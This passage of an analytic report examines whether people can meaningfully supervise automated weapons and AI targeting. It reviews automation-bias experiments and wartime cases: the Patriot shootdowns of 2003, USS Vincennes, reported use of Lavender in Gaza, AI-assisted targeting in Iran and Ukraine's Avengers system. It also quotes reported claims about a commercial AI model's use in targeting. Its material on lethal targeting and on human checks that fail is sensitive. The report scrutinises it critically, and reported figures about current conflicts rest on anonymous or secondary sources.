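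In the full report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) write that the veto version did best on several measures but also had more "catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Their overall score rewarded destroying targets and heavily penalised destroying forbidden ones. Even so, in the busier session the veto version scored significantly higher than one of the other three versions and no lower than the remaining two. A military could therefore choose the veto version for its good average score and get more of the mistakes it most wants to avoid. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may not be feasible for releasing weapons, though it may suit reconnaissance.

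They also watched how operators handled overload. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Ignoring some of the drones was the better strategy, but if drones attacked unless the operator vetoed each attack, the ignored ones would go on attacking unsupervised.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two levels of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which fits the idea that having to act keeps people attentive. This is only indirect evidence about whether people would veto a wrong target, because someone can respond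 quickly on a monitoring task and still accept one.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

Approval also has a weakness, which showed up when the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike could involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose a missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, and give up its original target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend the missile.

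Sixty-four engineering students took part after 90 minutes of training and a quiz that excluded six others. Each student received a printed table of missiles and targets and circled a choice while another student timed them. They did this once with the computer's ranking of the three best options and once without it. For half the students, the intelligence included a fact that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

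Students decided significantly faster with a recommendation from the computer. Recommendations did not significantly change how many answers they got right overall (p = 0.22), but students did worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.02). They also took no longer when it was wrong, so if they noticed that it conflicted with the intelligence, this did not slow them down.

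Each student answered only two problems, and the problems with misleading advice may have been harder anyway because they contained an extra fact to consider. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test doesn't establish cause and effect. They also appear to have used a statistical test designed for paired answers to compare two different groups of students, so the second p-value deserves little weight. The experiment offers suggestive evidence of automation bias, but that evidence is weaker than its frequent use in arguments about weapons implies.

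Every student in this experiment had to make a choice, so nobody had a veto. The results therefore concern cases where a person approving an attack actively chooses to send a missile to the wrong place, following a recommendation they had the information to reject.

Cummings and Guerlain responded by dividing the task between the computer and the operator. In their next prototype, the computer would find every missile able to reach the target, since searching through 128 missiles follows fixed rules and would overwhelm a person. It would not suggest which to use, because that choice could depend on information the algorithm didn't have, such as an intelligence agency's prediction that another target would soon appear.

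### Where more automation starts to hurt

A larger body of evidence supports dividing the work at about that point. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked the automation in each by how many of Parasuraman's four functions it covered, and how completely. These functions run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. The study then compared performance when the automation worked, performance when it failed, workload and situation awareness.

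As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. People given organised information still have to work out what to do, so they are better prepared for a software failure than people given a recommended action, who can skip that work.

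The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues gives more reason to worry about software recommending attacks at all than about replacing approval with a veto. It found that the drawbacks of automation were most likely to begin when a system starts selecting actions. A drone that marks a truck and asks for permission to attack has already selected an action, before a military changes the software from waiting for a yes to waiting for a no. The overall trend in the meta-analysis still suggests that further automation would not help people recover from failures.

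The trend may not hold everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should learn by observing complex work rather than by drawing conclusions from simpler tasks. They were replying to Kaber, who worried that individual experiments on levels of automation show inconsistent trends. Averaging 18 experiments makes the trend easier to see, but it doesn't guarantee that a commander, an intelligence cell and a drone crew will behave like one person at a simulator.

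### Missed events and wrong prompts

Automation can mislead people by giving a wrong prompt or by failing to give one when it is needed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using 80 students and a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act. The others had only the instruments. Everyone could see the instruments, which were always right, while the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

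When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. The researchers call these errors of omission and commission.

Students without an aid may have monitored better because they knew they were the only ones monitoring. A military therefore can't assume that adding an alert to a weapon's display will only help. Supervisors who learn to wait for a warning about civilians may stop looking for civilians themselves, and the software will sometimes fail to warn them.

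A supervisor who can veto an attack usually gets an alert that labels the target as valid. If the label is wrong, letting the attack continue resembles an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, even though the supervisor does nothing. It also takes less effort than following a prompt. The 65% figure is therefore relevant to both veto and approval. It comes from students with little experience or responsibility, so it doesn't predict how often trained operators would make the same mistake.

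### When people trust the software too little

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion that they were told came from either a person or an AI system. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

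People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more experience were the most prone to automation bias. The bias levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

This suggests that, contrary to the usual assumption, familiarity with software doesn't always make people rely on it more sensibly. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to an AI targeting system could leave a crew more biased. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people their level of experience. Those who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education, so the results can't show that a longer course would correct the bias. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with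 no one's life at stake.

Too much distrust also does harm. A supervisor who vetoes correct attacks lets real threats through, and a crew that gets many false alerts may begin to ignore the accurate ones. Many vetoes are therefore poor evidence of good supervision. The useful measure is how much more often people veto wrong attacks than correct ones. Someone who vetoes 30% of both is no better than chance at telling them apart.

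### Results with current AI

Most of these experiments predate today's AI systems, but later work has found similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six medical cases along with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, while the others scored about 85%. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output.

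This confirms the older results in one important respect, since even people with professional knowledge and relevant training followed bad advice. But the comparison with a drone strike is loose, because the doctors worked through written cases, with no enemy trying to mislead them and no attack that would go ahead if they did nothing.

In a broader review, Vaccaro and colleagues examined over a hundred studies of people working with AI, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. On average, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Decision tasks showed losses, and tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination did better than either alone when the AI did not outperform the person, and worse than the AI alone when it did.

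The review doesn't show that improved models lead to poorer outcomes, although Wilson and colleagues suggest they may. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 70%, and the two together 85%. If a new model is right 95% of the time and the pair now reaches 92%, the person reduces accuracy instead of improving it, but the pair still makes about half as many mistakes as before.

The review challenges the idea that a human check always improves decisions. If software became clearly better than people at identifying trucks, a supervisor who overruled it at every doubt could increase the number of mistakes. Whether that increase matters depends on the kind of mistake, because a count of correct decisions treats sparing an enemy truck and destroying a family car as equal errors. A commander might still want a supervisor who stops two wrong attacks and five right ones, even though this lowers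 overall accuracy.

Drivers of partly automated cars have an everyday version of the veto, because the car steers itself and they have to watch and take over when it goes wrong. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but other findings conflict with this. Results also conflict on whether supervising the car is as demanding as driving it. Inattention is a risk for these drivers, but it does not always occur.

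### Training, displays and explanations

Training evidently doesn't remove automation bias. The missile students had passed a quiz and the doctors had taken a 20-hour course. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards because users who misunderstand a system's abilities and limits contribute significantly to harmful incidents. But its comparison of Airbus and Boeing also finds that interface design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The two companies follow different philosophies, each with its own risks, and CSET considers no approach perfect.

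The information on a display can matter as much as who is reading it. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who got accurate advice from a computer did better than those who got none, but those who got wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, designers should show people the state of the aircraft and leave out the recommended action. A drone's display could similarly show the truck, its route and the people near it before any label such as "hostile". This would slow the supervisor somewhat, perhaps too much when there are only six seconds to decide.

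Small changes to a display can also make operators perform worse. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one display warned operators of upcoming busy periods. The warnings were much less certain for events 10 or 15 minutes away than for the next five minutes, but the display didn't show that. Under pressure, operators treated all the predicted busy periods as equally likely and did worse than people with much simpler displays. A target label that gives no indication of uncertainty might cause the same problem.

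In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations, using tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the people. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations did not add to that improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. If a drone's software mistook a length of pipe on a truck for a gun and highlighted it, the highlighting might likewise persuade a supervisor that the pipe was a weapon.

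Explanations could still help when they give people something to check. If a drone reports that it identified a truck from its shape alone, a supervisor who knows that civilians drive the same model has a reason to look again. Tests of each interface, with wrong targets included, would have to show whether supervisors do look again in the time available.

### From the simulator to a war

Researchers often make the software in an experiment fail much more frequently than it would in service, because they need to see errors within an hour. In the missile experiment, half the recommendations were wrong. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious, while a supervisor whose system fails once a month has little reason to be. People could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in the field than in the laboratory, even with better software.

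The sessions are also too short to reveal some problems. A thirty-minute session with four simulated drones cannot show what happens in the seventh hour of a night watch, or how well a crew identifies vehicles after a year of leaving that to software. So the evidence for automation bias is much more direct than the evidence for skill loss among weapon supervisors.

Participants in experiments also have different motives from soldiers. Cummings and Mitchell paid participants $10 an hour and offered $50 to the best performer. A soldier may be more careful because a mistake could kill a family, or quicker to approve an attack because hesitation could kill their friends. Real crews can ask a colleague for a second opinion, but they also answer to superiors who may want more strikes. The experiments don't show which of these pressures would have the most effect. They also rarely include an opponent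 who studies the software and arranges decoys to exploit its weaknesses.

In experiments, researchers know which targets were wrong and can tell participants afterwards. After a real strike, the supervisor may see only smoke before the next alert arrives, and may never learn who was hit. A supervisor who has allowed several wrong attacks could therefore become more confident in the system.

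## What happened when people supervised weapons and targeting systems in war?

The best evidence about supervision in war comes from air defence. When a military shoots down one of its own aircraft or an airliner, it knows that something went wrong, and investigators can compare what the crew believed with what the sensors recorded. There is much less public evidence about software that recommends ground targets, and most of it comes from journalists and their anonymous sources.

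### A British Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system made up of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Crews can switch between semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

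During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait, and Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, explains why. The computer judged aircraft and missiles partly by their flight paths, and the Tornado's descent fitted its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. The system also sent the aircraft an automatic "friend or foe" query and got no reply.

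The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in a mode that required human approval, so the crew could have refused to fire or waited. But they had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of identification that all coalition aircraft used.

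The crew had about a minute to decide, roughly four times the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues gave for a Patriot operator's veto. They still accepted the computer's label and fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The route planners had not accounted for the Patriot positions. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

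US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It found that the crew had followed the rules, had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The shooting is strong evidence that requiring approval doesn't guarantee an independent check. The crew had the authority to refuse and enough time to wait, but they had almost no evidence that the label was wrong, and their training hadn't encouraged them to doubt it. The shooting is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people made the decision to fire. The British report lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a cause, but it uses the word to mean that the battery was working without its own link to headquarters.

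### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could still track and classify targets, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched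 on its seeker, found an F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command gave a different account. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

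Neither account gives the time available for the decision. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, so they had a veto even after launch. An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to use that veto and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Commanders can decide against a punishment that a board recommends, so these statements can all be true.

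The two accounts of the launch are harder to reconcile. If Central Command is right, people at three posts reinforced each other's mistake and then chose to attack. In Hawley's account, a person had to act for the attack to begin, but didn't know that the action would start it. Commanders had added a human step to make the system safer, and in this account it failed because the director understood an order as "prepare" while the software treated it as a command to fire.

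### Operators trained to trust the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's way of operating also did not suit the war. Its procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust its software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

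There were so many friendly aircraft that even a small error rate was enough to kill people. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But it made only 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. A crew that judged Patriot by the thousands of aircraft it had correctly ignored would trust it far more than a crew that judged it by what it had fired at.

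The board called Patriot a substantial success at its main job, missile defence, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the US Army claimed all nine and said it was improving communications and the software that identifies aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

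Hawley traces the excessive trust back much further. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and in a nuclear war the military would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and harder to interpret. When the Army first deployed it in 1984, crews were told not to use the automatic mode. They began using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because those attacks left too little time for people to control each step. The apparent success led to complacency, and the Army then shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

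An Army briefing gives some support for this history. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army said officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied". Experiments are usually too short to show this kind of loss, so the briefing is better evidence of it. However, it is the Army's own diagnosis after a failure, not a measurement of the officers' skills.

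Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts they can. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that even he no longer knows what adequate training would be. He had warned the Army about its use of automation in 1992, which gave him a personal reason to see the shootdowns as vindication. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the trust placed in the software.

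Tighter human control also carried a risk. After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews then needed specific permission for every engagement, and getting it often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows. Patriot fired nothing more during the invasion, and by luck no more missiles came, so the stricter rule prevented further accidents but was never tested against an attack. Hawley still supports a high degree of automation against large salvos of missiles, where operators who tried to control every shot could be overwhelmed.

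The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened during tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. A similar mistake happened outside the Patriot system in December 2024, when a US Navy ship shot down a US Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

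### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield which served both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane and displayed its position, speed and altitude. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to judge what it was.

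According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the sensors collected accurate data. They showed an aircraft transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing along a civilian air route, though three or four miles from its centre. But a crew member picked up a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Operators had to move their equipment's search area by hand to follow an aircraft, so his may still have been pointing at the airfield and picked up another plane's signal. The airliner was also 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure and did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

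Captain Will Rogers could fire, hold fire or wait for more information. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he wanted to act before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles. As it neared that distance, a crew member told him it was descending, but it was climbing and above 13,000 feet. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first mistaken report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

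Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. In other words, people who already believed that an F-14 was attacking may have read the numbers to fit that belief. Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the crew of at least one other US ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly.

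Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's report and defended Captain Rogers. He thought the altitude error alone was unlikely to have determined the decision, because the aircraft could still have attacked from where it was and Rogers had other reasons to be suspicious. He also held Iran mainly responsible. Crowe was judging his own military, which is a reason to be cautious about whom he blamed. His acceptance that the sensor data were right and the crew misread the altitude is more credible, because it went against his own side's interest.

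Another explanation would put more of the blame on the equipment. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got a correct answer about the jet instead of the airliner. This would explain the altitude error, but an airport's history page is a weak source. Crowe said that the investigators could not satisfactorily reconcile the reported descent with the data.

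Either way, Crowe recommended that the ship's large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that crucial information be separated from the rest, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

The Vincennes case is good evidence against assuming that people will correct machines. Its crew had correct data and mislabeled the airliner themselves, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a computer's wrong label. But the case doesn't show that an autonomous weapon would have spared the airliner. A program that fired only at fast, descending aircraft might have held fire, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship without answering warnings would have fired sooner than Captain Rogers did.

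### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli military analysts reportedly approved AI-recommended targets so quickly that their approval meant little. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two of the military's decision support systems in +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants.

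Abraham's report on Lavender, published in April 2024, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war. An officer reviewing a target could in principle look at the underlying intelligence, but one source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the military knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that some of the people it wrongly marked had only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

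The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described its software as tools that help analysts, and Lavender as a database for comparing sources of intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

If the officers' account is accurate, the check could not have caught most of Lavender's mistakes. Suppose Lavender lists 100 people as militants and is wrong about ten of them, nine men and one woman. A reviewer who checks only that each target is male will remove the woman and approve the nine men. The reviewer has then approved every remaining target without checking whether any of them is a militant.

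A Patriot crew facing an incoming missile often can't get more time, but a military working through a list of names can assign more analysts or attack fewer people. Giving each of 37,000 people half an hour instead of 20 seconds would take 18,500 hours, or under five 40-hour weeks for 100 analysts. That would have been a considerable effort in wartime, but not an impossible one.

Anonymity protects sources who could face punishment, but it prevents outsiders from checking what each officer saw. The 20-second figure came from one officer and may not describe other units, and further checks could have followed his. The error rate covers mistakes in marking people, not wrongful deaths. The military's denial is just as hard to check without its logs of targets, approvals and rejections. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion essay mainly about Ukraine, says observers have already seen rubber-stamping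 in Gaza but gives no source.

The officers' account is still specific enough to be serious evidence that approval had become a formality. Even without a weapon that attacks by itself, a targeting office can lose most of its human judgement while analysts still open every file and approve every name.

### AI targeting in Iran and the school in Minab, 2026

American forces reportedly used AI to produce targets even faster in the war with Iran. They identified nearly a thousand in the first 24 hours with the help of an Anthropic chatbot, according to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet summarising a Washington Post report. Americans for Responsible Innovation says Anthropic's Claude model ran inside the Maven system, so this too was decision support.

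"Identified" could mean that the software found new targets, matched new intelligence to old ones, or ranked an existing list. These tasks carry different risks, because misidentifying a target can kill civilians, while misranking a lawful one wastes a missile. Public reports don't describe what the reviewers saw on their screens or how often they rejected a suggestion.

The number of targets doesn't show how long each review took. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but five reviewers on duty around the clock could spend about seven minutes on each target, and 50 could spend 72. People may also have studied many of the targets before the war began. The total is a reason to ask about staffing, but it doesn't establish that anyone approved a strike without properly reviewing it.

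During the same war, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to the Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. The article does not connect the strike to AI.

Investigators have not publicly established whether AI had any part in choosing the school. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that operations in Iran produced targeting errors and that it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the AI's recommendations. In March 2026, a group of US senators asked the defence secretary about the school and other civilian casualties. Neither the organisation's concern nor the senators' questions show what caused the strike. A school beside a base could be hit because of an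 old map, a wrong coordinate, a weapon that missed, a bad software recommendation or a reviewer's mistake. These causes could also combine, for example if software repeated an error from an outdated database and nobody noticed.

More automation could conceivably prevent some such errors. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This would give reviewers a second source of evidence, which the people who fired on the Tornado lacked. It would help only if the public map was right and somebody had time to look at the warning.

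### Workload and approval in Ukraine

Ukraine should be the best place to learn how people supervise AI day to day, but most public evidence covers the pressure they face rather than the decisions they make. The Avengers platform searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. It feeds these detections into Delta, a command system that gives Ukrainian forces a shared picture of the battlefield. People then validate the targets and decide which to strike with the available weapons.

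Ukrainian officials say Avengers filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. The essay asks whether exhausted analysts can properly re-examine so many results. At 45 seconds each, 12,000 reviews would take 150 hours, which four people could manage in a 40-hour week. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours and need 25 people. A large military could provide that many, so the volume alone doesn't prove that the checks are meaningless. Also, not every asset that Avengers finds is attacked.

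Staffing is a more worrying sign. The essay reports that frontline units operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. One brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Operators covering for missing colleagues probably work longer and review targets less carefully. This is an inference, because the essay has no data on their sleep, errors or time spent on each target.

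Moving operators away from the front could help. Ukraine wants them to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, its armed ground robots held positions for 45 days while their operators worked from safe locations. Safer operators may be less exhausted and live long enough to become experienced. But they also depend on longer communication links, and Ukraine ultimately wants its drones to be fully autonomous.

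Ukraine has also openly removed the approval step from some weapons. The Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception. The essay argues that requiring approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more military and civilian deaths. The case for removing approval is strong here for the same reasons as with the Phalanx gun on a ship.

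For attacks on the ground in Ukraine, a pilot still usually seems to pick the target, even if jamming then leaves the final seconds to software. An essay in The Cipher Brief overstates its case when it calls Ukraine empirical evidence that human oversight is giving way across modern combat. The essay shows that operators are in danger, understaffed and facing large numbers of targets, but it has no figures on how often they approve a target without checking it, overrule the software or skip a required step. It also says that most systems still have a person approving or supervising attacks.

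### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the system did | Human role | Time to decide | Main error or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Labelled an aircraft as a missile | Approval | About a minute | Crew accepted the label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that was not there | Approval, possibly by accident | Not public | Staff trusted the report, or misunderstood the firing mode |
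| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked an airliner correctly | Identification and decision to fire | Under five minutes | Crew misread the data |
| Lavender, Gaza | Marked people as suspected militants | Approval | About 20 seconds, by one account | Reviewer barely checked |
| Iran, 2026 | Helped to identify targets | Decision to strike | Not public | Nobody has publicly established an AI error |
| Avengers, Ukraine | Finds enemy assets in video | Validation | Not public | Heavy workload, with no figures on errors |

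More time would not always have been enough. The Vincennes had the longest known decision time and the best data, but its crew was under attack and had already settled on the wrong explanation. In the Tornado case, even a short wait would probably have helped, because the machine would have corrected itself. In Gaza, a longer review would have helped only if the analyst also had to examine why Lavender had marked the person.

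The crews in both cases needed a reliable second source of information and a habit of using it before they fired. Telling crews to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have addressed the error that killed the people on Flight 655, when a crew believed its own interpretation over the numbers on its screens.

None of these cases shows a supervisor failing to veto a ground attack that an autonomous weapon had started. The closest is the F/A-18 case, in which the software was in automatic mode and nobody aborted the missile in flight. In the Tornado, Vincennes and Gaza cases, people had to approve the attacks. Those cases make it doubtful that people would reliably veto wrong attacks, because they would have to make the same judgement and the attack would proceed if they were slow. But the cases can't show how many more wrong attacks would happen under a veto.

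The cases also cannot show how often supervision works, because militaries investigate disasters but rarely record when a person prevents one. Suppose in one war software proposes 100 wrong attacks and supervisors stop 95 of them. In another war it proposes six and they stop one. Investigators would find five wrong strikes in each war, each with a person who had failed to prevent it, even though supervisors stopped 95% of the wrong attacks in the first war and only 17% in the second.

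A few successes and near misses appear in the accounts of the disasters. Crowe mentions that the day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. Hawley refers to anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly hit friendly aircraft in 1991. If the crew in Kuwait had waited a little longer in 2003, the symbol on their screen would probably have changed and the Tornado would have landed, so the British would not have held an accident investigation.

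The record also leaves out many failures, especially mistaken strikes on people on the ground. Mistaken shootdowns are easier to discover because an air force notices when one of its planes doesn't return, and an airline has a list of its passengers. But if an analyst approves a strike on a farmer whom software has wrongly marked as a fighter, the military may count him as a dead enemy. The mistake then makes both the software and the analyst look more accurate than they are.

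## Can a supervisor's veto amount to meaningful human control?

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have refused the attack but had little evidence to judge by. The analyst who reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each Lavender target could also have refused. What was missing in both cases is usually called *meaningful human control*. People disagree about what this standard requires, so whether a veto can meet it depends on which account one accepts.

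The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2013 the group's Richard Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes him as saying that efforts to prohibit such weapons should focus on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at one meeting.

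*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Its second premise is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control. The same reasoning applies to a supervisor's veto, because leaving a stop button alone can take even less awareness than pressing "fire".

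Neither premise establishes how much awareness is enough. Article 36 (2016) says it always presented the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate. Other writers have since tried to turn it into a test.

### One supervisor and twenty drones

Suppose a commander sends the twenty drones from the earlier calculation over a fixed stretch of road for an hour to attack military trucks. Each drone attacks unless the single supervisor vetoes the attack in time. With the same invented figures, the supervisor reviews 80 of the 120 alerts and never sees the other 40. The drones make 114 correct attacks and about three wrong ones.

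Roff and Moyes list four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

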